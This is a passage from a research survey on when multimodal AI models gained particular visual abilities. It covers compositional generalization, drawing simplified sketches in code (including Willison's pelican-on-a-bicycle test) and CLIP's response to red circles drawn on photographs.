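Abilities with more parts start later and then rise more steeply. The chance of success reaches one half after 14 steps for one part, 24 for two, 36 for four and 49 for eight, so each doubling of the number of parts adds only 10 to 13 steps.

This explains the order of BAGEL's abilities better than it explains the gaps between them. If ordinary editing needed only understanding and generation, it should have appeared soon after generation, which appeared at 0.68 trillion tokens, but it took almost four times as many. Either editing has a slow part of its own, such as leaving the rest of the picture unchanged, or BAGEL saw too few examples early on.

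In the shape experiments, colour was also learned slowly and delayed everything else. The number of examples mattered too. About ten pictures of a large blue circle were enough to teach the model to change colour, but it learned to change shape only once the number of large red triangles passed a higher threshold. With a badly chosen set of four training combinations, the model learned to draw small triangles where it should have drawn circles, and further training on the missing combinations didn't fix this.

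Okawa and colleagues compare their setup to research on fruit flies, which can suggest hypotheses about people but not settle them. A test on photographs of faces partly confirmed that models learn the combinations in their training data before new ones. However, the model learned one new combination before the training combinations, which the team attributed to a gender imbalance in the photographs.

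Some combinations bring no delay at all. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, selected test pictures whose objects had all appeared in a CLIP model's training data, but never together. CLIP found the right picture for a caption about as often as it did for familiar combinations. The success rate followed the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies:

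$f_{\text{avg}} = \left(f_1 \cdot f_2 \cdots f_n\right)^{1/n}$

If one object appears in a million pictures and another in a hundred, the geometric mean of their counts is 10,000. Making either object ten times as common raises the mean equally, but this takes 9 million more pictures for the common object and only 900 for the rare one. Adding pictures of the rarest object is therefore the most efficient way to raise the mean, and that object is usually the bottleneck.

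This test requires less than image generation does. CLIP can find a picture of a dog and a kite by looking for each object separately, without considering how they relate. Wiedemer and colleagues expect that binding attributes to several objects, as in "a red dog and a blue kite", may be less predictable. They left out actions and styles because these are hard to count automatically.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) assume that each piece of text draws on a random handful of basic skills, and that a model's avoidable loss (the part above the floor in the scaling law) reflects mistakes in using them. As avoidable loss falls with scale, those mistakes have to disappear across the whole range of texts. They prove that the model's ability to combine skills then improves almost as fast as its ability to use single skills. With 10,000 skills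 there are about 400 trillion groups of four, far more than any training set contains, so a model that handles even a tenth of them must be combining skills in new ways.

The theory is hopeful because it assumes random mixing, an assumption that images probably violate. Web pages contain many pictures and captions, but few pairs that show a photograph before and after a requested change. A related theory, *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024), defines emergence as growth in the number of skills a model can combine while staying under a set error rate, and predicts a sharp transition as models get larger.

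The structure of the data can also affect the order in which abilities appear. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) trained generators on artificial data with nested rules, in which small groups of symbols combine into successively larger ones. The models learned the low-level rules first and needed more data for each higher level. In between, their output was correct locally but not as a whole. The team confirmed this on ImageNet pictures and web text, where output stayed coherent over longer spans as training progressed. A forecaster might therefore expect a generator to get textures and object parts right well before the overall arrangement of a scene.

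### Abilities without training data of their own

Several recent unified models can do things their developers did not train them to do. The model in *Cheers* was trained on pictures, captions and questions about images, but not on editing or on prompts with more than one image. It could still change a background to blue, turn an apple into a watermelon, and combine a pepper from one picture with broccoli from another in a single image. These are a few selected examples without scores, so they show that the model can do these tasks, but not how reliably.

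*EMMA* (He, Wei et al., 2025) describes a unified model that follows Chinese instructions for generating and editing images, although its training data for those tasks contained no Chinese. The model also carries out multi-step requests, although nearly all its editing examples had a single instruction in English. The researchers suspect that the Chinese came from the image-understanding data and the multi-step skill from examples of written-out reasoning. If so, this is the same kind of recombination that Spravil and colleagues found in models that captioned pictures in languages without caption data. *EMMA* also gives examples rather than scores.

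*Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) reports that extra training on English data alone improved BAGEL's editing on a Chinese test as well. BAGEL's score for world knowledge in generated images fell slightly, which the researchers take as a sign that knowledge depends more on the coverage of the training data.

If image editing combines understanding and generation, training on it should improve both. *Uni-Edit* (2026) tested this with 148,000 editing examples whose instructions contain a question to solve. Training on these alone improved understanding, generation and editing in two unified models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro. This fits the idea that understanding and generation share parts of the model, although both models could understand and generate images before this training.

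Image-editing models have also picked up some classical computer-vision skills. *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (2026) tested whether three of them could turn a photograph into a map of distances, surface directions or object types without being trained for the task. All three recovered relative distances. Results on the other maps varied more, partly because correct answers must follow an artificial colour code. LongCat scored best on two of the three distance tests but had trouble with the code for surface directions. A low score on a colour-coded map can reflect a failure to interpret the scene or only unfamiliarity with the code, which makes it hard to tell when such an ability first appeared.

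A model that can state a fact in text cannot always depict it in an image. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) changed facts about 2,971 subjects in unified models by adjusting their parameters with methods from research on language-only models. The models gave the new fact in text up to about 92% of the time, but their best accuracy when generating an image directly was 18.5%. Although the gap may be smaller for facts learned during training, the researchers traced it to a general cause, a poor match between how a model stores the changed fact and the signals that steer its image generation. Prompting the models to recall the fact in words before drawing raised image accuracy by up to 18.6 points.

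## Can models simplify a picture, and did language training alone teach it?

Large language models can cut a ten-page report down to a paragraph, so a forecaster who had seen only their results on text might have predicted that models able to handle images could cut a photograph down to a sketch. That prediction was about half right. Models trained only on text could draw rough but recognisable pictures by writing code, and by late 2026 the best models did this well. But over the same period developers were also making models larger, training them on images and, in some cases, training them to draw, and none of the experiments below separates the effects of these changes.

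### What the analogy with summarising assumes

A writer summarises a report by deciding which points matter and stating them in fewer words. The analogy with simplifying a picture assumes that a model can rank the picture's parts as it ranks the points in a text, and then draw the important ones.

Language training alone more plausibly taught models which parts of an object matter most than how those parts are shaped. People who write about bicycles mention wheels, pedals and handlebars far more often than valve caps, so a model can learn from text which parts a drawing of a bicycle needs. Text contains much less about shape. For example, few people describe where the frame meets the rear axle, because anyone who needs to know can look at a bicycle.

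The training data also differ. The web is full of texts paired with summaries, such as news stories with headlines, papers with abstracts and forum posts that end in "TL;DR". In 2019, OpenAI got its language model GPT-2 to summarise articles by adding "TL;DR:" after them, although the results were barely better than three sentences picked at random. Icons and clip art are also common online, but they seldom appear beside a detailed picture of the same thing.

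Even for text, the quality of summaries depended on more than model size. In *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), OpenAI researchers trained models on people's choices between pairs of summaries, and these models beat much larger ones that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries. A forecaster who extrapolates from summarising text to simplifying pictures should therefore expect models to need some direct training on the visual task too.

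### How people decide what to leave out

Fan, Hawkins and colleagues (2019), in *Pragmatic inference and visual abstraction enable contextual flexibility during visual communication*, paired 192 people online for a drawing game. Both partners saw the same four objects, in different positions. One partner drew a target object and the other tried to pick it out. In some rounds the four objects were of different kinds, such as a dog, a chair, a bird and a car, and in others they were all of one kind, such as four dogs.

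People spent 13.7 seconds on a drawing when the objects differed and 30.3 seconds when they were alike. The quick drawings also covered less of the canvas with ink (4.2% against 5.4%), but partners chose correctly 99.7% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the slower, more detailed drawings. The team then showed the drawings to 112 new people, who had to choose among all 32 objects in the study. They matched 54.2% of the detailed drawings to the right object but only 37.5% of the quick ones. The quick drawings therefore contained less information, but they mostly left out information the partner didn't need.

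Fan and colleagues explain this with two abilities. One is judging how strongly a sketch *s* resembles an object *o*, written sim(*s*, *o*). The other is judging what a viewer needs in order to tell the target *t* from the alternatives. Leaving out a scaling constant, their simulated viewer picks the target with probability

$V = \frac{e^{\text{sim}(s,t)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{\text{sim}(s,o_i)}}$

and the value of a sketch is

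$U = w_i\left[\,w_d \ln V + (1-w_d)\,\text{sim}(s,t)\,\right] - w_c\,C(s)$

*C* is the cost of the sketch, which rises with the time it takes to draw. The weights *w* set how much each term matters, and the team fitted them to the players' drawings. The following example uses invented numbers to show how the formula works.

| Sketch of a dog | Alternatives | Resemblance to target | Resemblance to each alternative | Viewer picks the target |
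|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rough | Chair, bird, car | 2 | 0 | 71% |
| Detailed | Chair, bird, car | 4 | 0 | 95% |
| Rough | Three other dogs | 2 | 1.8 | 29% |
| Detailed | Three other dogs | 4 | 2 | 71% |

Extra detail raises ln *V* by 0.29 when the alternatives are a chair, a bird and a car, and by 0.90 when they are other dogs. If the penalty for the extra time is between those two amounts, a sensible sketcher draws the rough version in the first game and the detailed version in the second.

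The team also tested the model with parts removed. Without the viewer, or without the cost, it fitted the players' drawings much worse and chose the sketch suited to the situation no more often than chance. (The full model did so only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%, so the theory is a decent start and not much more.)

Only one of these abilities has an obvious counterpart in language. The viewer term comes from research on how speakers choose their words, and the text used to train language models contains many examples of writers adjusting to what their readers already know. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that infants, people from places without a tradition of pictures, and some other primates can recognise line drawings of familiar objects without prior experience of drawings. This suggests that the ability to recognise resemblance comes from ordinary seeing, which a text-only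 model doesn't have.

### How vision models read a four-second sketch

For *SEVA*, more than 5,000 people drew about 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object, from lions to banjos. Each person saw a photograph with its name and had at most 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds to draw. The instructions ruled out backgrounds, arrows and text, so people could convey the object only by drawing it.

The researchers then asked 1,709 people to name what a sample of 8,192 sketches showed, choosing from a list of 1,854 labels. People could give up to five guesses per sketch.

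| Time to draw | Human labels that named the right object | Preference for related labels (0.5 = none, 1 = strongest) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 3.1% | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9% | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9% | 0.79 |

These accuracies look very low, partly because the list was long and extra guesses count against the score. The last column is more informative. Even for the sparsest sketches, people's wrong answers tended to be close in meaning to the right one, and more detail brought them closer. Simplifying a picture seems to remove its precise meaning before its general meaning.

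The team compared these answers with those of 17 vision models, mostly image classifiers, along with CLIP. They trained a simple classifier on each model's internal vectors to name the sketches. Like people, the models became more accurate and less uncertain as the sketches gained detail. But the models' errors and uncertainty on individual sketches matched people's much less closely than people's matched each other's. The classifiers could output only 128 labels while people chose from 1,854, so the raw accuracies aren't comparable, and the researchers rightly relied on these patterns instead.

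CLIP was among the most accurate models and the closest to people. It was the only one of the 17 trained on pairs of images and captions, but it also trained on about 300 times as many images as a typical ImageNet model, and web images include drawings and logos. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of the captions, the number of images and the kind of images. The researchers also didn't compare different sizes of the same model, and all 17 are image models with no large language model attached, so the results are a baseline from 2023 and not a guide to current VLMs.

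CLIPasso is a program that uses CLIP to make sketches. It starts with a fixed number of curves and adjusts them until CLIP's vectors for the sketch and for a photograph are close. The SEVA team had it draw the same 2,048 photographed objects with 4, 8, 16 or 32 strokes and asked another 1,481 people to label the results. People recognised CLIPasso's sketches about as often as human ones at the matching level of detail, though matching 4 strokes to 4 seconds of human drawing is a bit arbitrary. The labels people gave to the two kinds of sketch were similar when CLIPasso used many strokes but diverged when it used few.

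Fan and colleagues' formula suggests a reason. CLIPasso uses the resemblance term and a stroke budget but does not model a viewer. With 32 strokes, a sketch can resemble the photograph in most respects, so it hardly matters which it captures first. With four strokes, the sketcher must choose the one or two features that identify the object, and resemblance to one particular photograph is a poor guide to that choice.

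### Drawings from models trained on text

A model that outputs only text can draw by writing code that describes shapes and positions. In 2023, Microsoft researchers asked an early version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams. At that time OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on text alone, according to The Decoder's *Unicorn, pelican, Middle-earth*. The drawing was a crude arrangement of ovals and lines, but recognisably a unicorn. When the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked the model to add one, it put the horn on the head.

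The researchers repeated the request at intervals over a month while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the unicorns became more sophisticated. This is closer to a comparison of checkpoints than of model sizes, because more training improved the drawings, presumably without changing the number of parameters.

*A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (2024), by researchers at MIT, tested more systematically what text alone can teach. The team asked language models to write code that draws shapes, objects and whole scenes, and to name what a given piece of code would draw. The models were good at arranging several objects in a scene but poor at textures, precise shapes and places where two surfaces touch. They were also better at drawing things than at recognising them from code. The team then trained an image network only on pictures the language models had drawn, and the network could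 make sensible judgements about real photographs.

This is the strongest evidence that language training alone teaches something about how things look, but it is weaker evidence of simplification. Simplifying in Fan and colleagues' sense requires choosing a rough version when a detailed one was possible, and a text-only model draws a horse as an oval with four lines because it can't draw a better one.

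### The pelican record

The longest public record of models drawing in code is a test that the programmer Simon Willison started as a joke. He asks nearly every new language model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a text format that describes a picture as shapes with coordinates. The table gives his verdicts on some of the drawings. Those for November 2025 come from a talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026), and those for September 2026 come from *The Pelican comparison grid for Astra is pretty interesting* (Willison, 2026).

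| Date | Model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Gemma 3n, a small Google model for laptops and phones | Like a grey pig above a rail cart |
| June 2025 | Mistral Small 3.2, 24 billion parameters | Pretty good for a model that fits on a laptop |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | Pretty good, with spokes on the wheels |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 | Both "pretty terrible", with misshapen frames |
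| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Still clearly a bunch of abstract shapes |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Much better at every level of reasoning effort |

The table shows rough improvement over time, but two of the strongest models of November 2025 got a harsher verdict than Kimi K2 had in July, probably because Willison was looking back from September 2026 and his standard had risen. He also judges single drawings, which vary a lot. He ran Gemma 3n twice, once from a 7.5-gigabyte file and once from a larger file that stored the same parameters more precisely, and the second drawing was far better.

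The small models also had trouble recognising their own pictures. Gemma 3n described its better pelican as a diagram of a molecule, and Mistral Small 3.2 described its own as a duck hanging from a hook. Mistral's code included a part labelled "Basket with fish", which appeared on screen as a tiny orange rectangle with a red dot in it. The summarising analogy fails here because the model could choose a fitting detail in words but could not draw it as a recognisable shape.

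### Size, sight or practice

Kimi K2 was trained only on text, so its pelican, like GPT-4's unicorn, shows that a model can draw something recognisable without training on images. Most leading models since then have also trained on images, including Kimi K3, which Willison tested in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra. Recent drawings therefore can't show how well these models would draw if they had trained on text alone.

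A model that can see its own output can also catch mistakes in it. In November 2026, Willison asked Gemini 4 Neon for a poster about the kākāpō, a flightless parrot. The tool he used did not show the model its rendered drawing, and the model left text spilling out of its frame until Willison sent screenshots. Language-only scaling provides no equivalent way to check layout.

Developers may also have trained models to draw. People have long suspected that labs practise on Willison's prompt, because his results get so much attention. An OpenAI researcher, Aidan McLaughlin, denied it with the words "we do not hill climb on svg art", as Willison reported in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (To hill climb is to keep adjusting a model to raise one score.)

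Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested whether labs had trained their models on the famous prompt for a pelican on a bicycle. If a lab had, its pelicans on bicycles should look better than, for example, its flamingos on scooters. Seven models from seven companies drew eight animals on six vehicles, three times each, for a total of 1,008 drawings, and another model scored each drawing from 1 to 5. Across all the models, the pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. After Castillo adjusted for how hard each combination is to draw, no lab's pelicans on bicycles were reliably better than expected from its other drawings.

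The test could have missed a small advantage, because the uncertainty was about 0.6 points either way on a five-point scale. It also can't detect whether a lab trained on SVG drawing in general, since that would improve all of the lab's drawings together. Castillo considers this the more plausible explanation and points out that Google does it openly. So at least one leading developer's drawings improved partly through direct training, but we don't know by how much.

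More reasoning before answering improves a drawing too, up to a point. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash drew a goofy but recognisable pelican with reasoning on, and a weirdly shaped yellow one with it off. But Willison preferred GPT-5.6 Sol's second-highest reasoning setting to its highest. A newer model can improve a drawing more than extra reasoning does, as Astra on its lowest setting beat Sol on every setting.

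In 2025, models that drew better pelicans also tended to be better at other tasks, so general ability might have helped predict drawing. By July 2026 Willison was losing faith in this link, as he explains in *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican* (Willison, 2026), and he now finds comparisons within a model family more useful. The link may have weakened because some labs had started training on drawing and others had not, but the test could equally have become too easy to tell good models apart.

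### Measuring whether a sketch is recognisable

In *SketchAgent*, Vinker, Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced one person's judgment with a score. They gave models a canvas with a numbered 50-by-50 grid and a simple stroke language for listing the grid squares each line should pass through. A program then fits smooth curves to those points. The models had no extra training, only instructions and one example drawing of a house.

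Each model drew ten sketches in each of 50 categories. CLIP then classified each one. The last row gives the result for human drawings from Quick, Draw!, an online game in which people have about 20 seconds to draw something.

| Who drew the sketches | CLIP's first guess was right | Right answer among CLIP's first five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 13% | 27% |
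| GPT-4o | 15% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 44% |
| People | 27% | 49% |

GPT-4o did nearly four times as well as GPT-4o mini, which is consistent with the idea that drawing improves with size. These two are the closest here to a large and a small version of one model, but OpenAI hasn't published either model's parameter count, and their training also differs. The Claude results are evidence against the idea, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was newer and cheaper to use than Claude 3 Opus and did much better. Two pairs of commercial models are not enough to establish a trend with size or a threshold.

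The score also depended heavily on the prompt. When the team replaced the prompt's complete drawing of a house with an example of a single stroke, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 23% to 7%. When they removed the instruction to plan the drawing first, it fell to 14%. Someone who tried only the single-stroke prompt would have concluded that the model could barely draw. Any claim that drawing emerged at a certain model therefore has to specify the prompt.

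These numbers measure how recognisable the drawings are, but simplification also depends on how few strokes they need. People seem to do better at this. Most of the human drawings had one to six strokes, while the model's usually had five to ten, and CLIP still recognised the human ones slightly more often. The advantage may be small, though. When Vinker and colleagues compared only sketches with four to seven strokes, the model's drawings and the human ones became recognisable at a similar pace as strokes were added. The difference in CLIP's first guesses is also within the margin of error, and CLIP is a stand-in for a human viewer.

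The failures are similar to Mistral's basket of fish. Asked for a unicorn, SketchAgent accurately described the horn and other important parts, but its drawing was unrecognisable. In another trial, GPT-4o had to finish a drawing of a house by joining two of five numbered points. It named the right pair but drew the line in the wrong place, even after several attempts. Vinker and colleagues attributed such errors to models being optimised mainly for text, and expected better vision to fix them. The improvement in 2026 is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

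### Icons for idioms

A good icon has to convey a meaning as well as look like a thing. *More Than Meets the Eye* (Wei He, 2026) tests how VLMs handle this with a benchmark called DIVA, built from 100 English noun pairs that have a literal and an idiomatic sense. A "night owl", for example, can be a bird in the dark or a person who stays up late. Google's image generator Gemini 3 Pro Image redrew existing detailed pictures of both senses as flat icons without texture, lighting or background clutter. Three people reviewed each batch of four candidates and chose the best one if it kept the intended meaning. Otherwise, they sent the batch back for another attempt.

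The test gives a model the bare phrase and measures how well it rates each picture as a match. The literal bias is

$b = S(\text{literal picture}) - S(\text{idiomatic picture})$

where *S* is the model's rating. A positive *b* means that the model favours the bird over the person.

| Model | Type | Literal bias, detailed pictures | Literal bias, icons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 (0.4 billion parameters) | Contrastive | 0.241 | 0.162 |
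| MetaCLIP 2 | Contrastive | 0.247 | 0.170 |
| EVA-CLIP (18 billion) | Contrastive | 0.258 | 0.179 |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7 billion) | Answers in words | 0.169 | 0.108 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion) | Answers in words | 0.138 | 0.081 |
| InternVL3 (78 billion) | Answers in words | 0.131 | 0.072 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Answers in words | 0.064 | 0.019 |
| GPT-5 | Answers in words | 0.058 | 0.014 |

All eight models favoured the literal picture, though less so with icons. The ratings come from similarity scores for the contrastive models, the probability of answering "yes" for the three open VLMs, and stated confidence for GPT-5 and Claude, so the numbers are comparable only within each group. Among the contrastive models, the one with 18 billion parameters was slightly more literal than the one with 0.4 billion. Among the open VLMs, the bias fell a little from 7 to 78 billion parameters. However,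 these models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size. The study's conclusion that scale alone doesn't remove the bias is fair for this range, but testing several sizes within one model family would be much more informative.

A model's bias can shrink without its understanding improving. In one example, InternVL3 rated the detailed pictures for "night owl" 0.92 (literal) and 0.55 (idiomatic), and the icons 0.68 and 0.61. The gap shrank from 0.37 to 0.07, mostly because the rating for the owl fell, while the rating for the person rose by only 0.06.

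A second test deals with part of this objection. Models got a short description of the intended sense and had to choose the right picture from five. Accuracy was higher with icons than with detailed pictures, rising from 78.5% to 91.3% for GPT-5 and Claude, from 61.8% to 74.2% for the open VLMs, and from 42.3% to 58.7% for the contrastive models. So the icons did convey the meanings better, but it is unclear whether simplicity was the reason. Three people had chosen each icon from several candidates because it showed the intended meaning well, so the icons may have been clearer pictures as well as simpler ones. Flat icons are also very common online, and He accepts that the models may just be familiar with the style.

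DIVA tested what eight models understood, but it also shows that by 2026 an image generator could turn a detailed scene into an icon that kept an abstract meaning, at least when people discarded the failures. In earlier tests of geometry, such as rotations, VLMs did much worse on sketches than on natural photographs. Simplified pictures seem to help when the question is about meaning and to hurt when it is about exact shape.

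### Do simplified pictures help models reason?

If leaving out detail makes meaning easier to find, a model might answer questions about a photograph better when it is also given a sketch of it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Visual Abstract Thinking Empowers Multimodal Reasoning*, on tasks such as counting objects, finding the odd one out and judging how a camera had turned. Separate programs, ranging from simple edge detectors to networks trained to produce line drawings, made the sketches.

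On average, scores rose by about 15% for GPT-4o, 5 to 8% for Gemini 2.0 Pro (depending on which of the paper's averages one uses), and 1 to 2% for Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion parameters. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have benefited most because of its larger scale and its training. That is a guess, because the experiment compares three models from three developers and doesn't vary size while keeping the rest constant.

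A control in the same paper weakens the main result. The team also gave GPT-4o the original photograph twice, with no sketch at all.

| Task | Photograph only | Photograph twice | Sketch only | Photograph and sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the odd one out (%) | 25.5 | 39.2 | 31.4 | 45.1 |
| Visual illusions (%) | 55.6 | 58.3 | 56.9 | 61.9 |
| Counting (out of 200) | 123 | 180 | 170 | 185 |
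| Comparing rotations (%) | 50.5 | 86.2 | 95.0 | 94.5 |

Repeating the photograph produced about 90% of the improvement in counting and 70% in finding the odd one out. Much of the benefit therefore came from the two-image prompt rather than from simplification, though the sketch added something in every row. GPT-4o also did better with only the sketch than with only the photograph on all four tasks, so the detail missing from the sketch wasn't helping it.

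On other tasks the missing detail mattered. GPT-4o's score for estimating the angle of a rotation fell from 58.3% to 50.3% with a sketch added, and counting small objects in crowded scenes got slightly worse. The programs that made the sketches had no access to the question, so they removed the same detail whether the question was about the number of cars or the colour of one of them. A person sketching for a colleague would keep whatever the question needed, as the players in Fan and colleagues' game did. The experiment tests whether models can use simplified pictures, but it leaves the choice of what to omit to the sketching programs.

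### How the ability arrived

The best drawings of late 2026 come from models that write code. Willison (2026), in *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, considers models released in the second half of the year much better at visual reasoning and design than earlier ones, and expects a useful result from almost any request for a simple picture. For a kākāpō poster, Gemini 4 Neon first searched for facts, then drew the parrot on a branch with red rimu fruit, which the birds need in order to breed. Including the fruit was a good choice that goes beyond neat geometry, and knowledge from text can supply it.

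Willison once thought that Anthropic, which had no image generator, would need one to serve customers who want slides and designs, but Claude now makes those by writing code. He sees this as a variant of the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones. This is the best argument for the forecaster's original inference, since it implies that visual design ability was a by-product of general progress. However, Willison gives no scores, and the models he praises had been trained on images. At least one of their developers had also trained its models specifically to draw SVGs, so their drawing ability was not just a by-product.

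Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder now at Anthropic, also thinks drawing has improved. According to The Decoder, he believes the pelican test is close to its ceiling and has moved on to asking Claude Opus 5 for a three-dimensional scene from a paragraph of *The Lord of the Rings*. The scene took about 5,500 lines of code and cost roughly ten dollars, and he describes it as rough but fun.

Diagrams are harder than illustrations because each part has to be the right part in the right place. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *ChatGPT's “powerful new image engine”*, examined a bicycle diagram from ChatGPT's image generator, which draws pixels instead of writing code. The diagram looked impressive at first, but it labelled the large rear gear "rear brake" and the rear brake as part of the frame, and the line for "spoke" ended in blank space. A tandem bicycle, for which fewer labelled examples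 exist, came out worse. These are two examples from a critic looking for errors, and Marcus admits that the average person couldn't draw the tandem either. Still, code-writing models made similar mistakes in Castillo's larger test in July 2026, where the judge found a missing or disconnected part in two thirds of the bicycles.

Simplification therefore involves several abilities, which developed at different times. In SEVA, recognition of simplified pictures improved gradually as the pictures gained detail, and by the time of DIVA the best VLMs recognised icons well. Drawing simplified pictures in code went from crude in 2023 to good in 2026, and progress seems to have sped up in the second half of 2026. These studies do not show that this was emergence in Wei and colleagues' sense, because none of them plotted a family of models by size. Direct training played some part, both in Google's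 SVG work and in unified models such as BAGEL, whose training data included examples that turn an object into a design sketch.

None of this work tests whether models can choose what to leave out for a particular viewer. Fan and colleagues' game would make a good test. Researchers could have VLMs of several sizes from one family draw the same target, shown first with unlike objects and then with similar ones, and count the strokes. The matching language-only models could play from written descriptions and draw in SVG. If the larger language-only models already used fewer strokes when the alternatives were easy to tell apart, the analogy with summarising would have made a correct prediction.

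## Do models respond to emphasis in an image, and can they add it?

Models respond to emphasis, and by late 2026 the best ones could also add it. CLIP can use a red circle on a photograph to pick out one part of it, although nobody deliberately trained it to, and its best version does so three times as accurately as its smallest. That improvement came from growth in the image encoder and its training data, not in a language model. Leading VLMs can mark up a picture to explain an answer, zoom into a detail and exaggerate a face. Developers trained models directly for some of these skills, especially zooming.

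### Naming a bird's parts with a red circle

CLIP scores only whole images, so it has no built-in way to answer a question about one part of an image. Shtedritski, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2023), in *What does CLIP know about a red circle?*, found that drawing a plain red circle around the part is enough. Their simplest test uses CUB, a set of bird photographs with labelled points such as the beak. CLIP has to work out which name belongs to which point:

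1. Make one copy of the photograph for each point, and draw a red circle around that point.
2. Write one caption for each name, such as "an image of the beak".
3. Have CLIP score every copy against every caption.
4. Choose the one-to-one matching of names and points that best fits the whole table of scores.

With each point circled in the photograph, the best CLIP model matched 58.2% of the names to the right point, compared with 8.2% by chance. A random matching gets one name right per photograph on average, so that chance rate implies about 12 points per bird. When the team cropped the photograph around each point instead, the same model matched 25.5%. The team thinks context may explain the difference, since a circle leaves the whole photograph in view and a close crop of an eye shows little of the bird.

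Circles also worked better than other marks. In an early version of the test without step 4, circles scored 33.5%, arrows 28.3%, squares 24.1% and crosses 21.5%, averaged over colours and sizes. Red was the best colour for a circle, but only slightly, at 36.4% compared with 32.4% for yellow, the worst. The size of the circle changed results by a similar amount, four or five points.

Circling can also help CLIP find an object from a description such as "fourth dog from the right". A separate program proposes boxes around objects, the team circles each object in its own copy of the image, and CLIP picks the copy that best fits the description. On RefCOCO+, where descriptions mention only appearance, this found the right object 55.3% of the time, against 47.9% for the best earlier zero-shot method, which relied on crops. Circling did worse than the crop method on one set of objects other than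 people (39.9% against 47.1%).

### Did the ability emerge with scale?

Shtedritski and colleagues call this an emergent ability and compare it to arithmetic in GPT models, where only the largest did well. The table gives some of their results on the bird test. Cherti and colleagues trained the OpenCLIP models on LAION's public data. The encoder cuts an image into squares, and the number after the slash in a model's name is the width of each square in pixels.

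| Model | Image encoder's parameters | Training pairs | Names matched to the right point |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 87 million | 400 million | 19.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 86 million | 400 million | 22.2% |
| CLIP RN50x16 (a different design) | 167 million | 400 million | 30.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 400 million | 47.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, higher resolution | 304 million | 400 million | 58.2% |
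| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 87 million | 2 billion | 19.4% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 | 304 million | 2 billion | 33.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 632 million | 2 billion | 45.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-g/14 | 1.01 billion | 2 billion | 44.2% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-G/14 | 1.84 billion | 2 billion | 50.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/16, trained by another team | 303 million | 15 million | 15.0% |

This doesn't quite fit Wei and colleagues' definition of emergence, because the smallest CLIP model here already had a weak form of the ability, scoring more than twice the chance rate. The scores also rise in several steps rather than staying flat and then jumping.

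This skill grew much faster than general recognition, which does look unusual. Shtedritski and colleagues report that the biggest CLIP models improved on the smallest by 250% at matching points, but by only 20% on ImageNet. The 250% seems to be a ratio and not an increase, because the average of their four scores (names to points and points to names, on CUB and on a second set of animal photographs) goes from 22.6% to 57.5%. This is 2.5 times as high, or an increase of about 154%. That is still nearly eight times the increase on ImageNet, so extrapolating from ImageNet accuracy would have badly underestimated how well the larger models match points.

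The scaling was in the image encoder. CLIP's text side only turns captions into vectors, and no language model is involved. The last step in the CLIP series, from 47.9% to 58.2%, added no parameters. It gave the encoder a larger image, 336 pixels wide, which showed a small circle and the part inside it in more detail. Finer detail alone wasn't enough for a large gain, though, since ViT-B/16 cuts the image into four times as many squares as ViT-B/32 and gained only three points.

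Training data mattered at least as much. An encoder with 303 million parameters reached 15.0% after training on 15 million pairs, while one of almost the same size and design reached 47.9% with 400 million. Yet OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 was trained on five times as many pairs as CLIP's and scored 14 points lower. Even OpenCLIP's largest encoder, with six times the parameters, fell short of CLIP's best result. Shtedritski and colleagues suspect that LAION's filters, which favoured attractive pictures, removed many images with marks on them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

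To see whether CLIP could have learned about marks from its training data, they searched 6 million images from a public subset of it. A classifier ranked the images by how likely they were to contain marks, and the team checked the top 10,000 by hand. They found 70 images with drawn-on marks, or about 0.001% of the 6 million. At that rate, CLIP's 400 million pairs would include about 4,700 marked images. The true number could be higher, because the classifier must have missed some, and news sites, which often circle things in images, may use more marks than the openly licensed photographs in the sample.

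The team concluded that only a large model trained on a very large dataset can learn from examples this rare. This fits the table and the finding that CLIP's accuracy on a concept depends on how often the concept appears in training. The evidence is correlational, since the team did not train matched models with and without the marked images. Language-only models had shown a similar pattern, such as GPT-2 picking up some translation from examples scattered across the web. A forecaster could have guessed from this that big vision models would learn rare conventions in web images, but not which conventions or at what encoder size.

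### What the circle does inside the model

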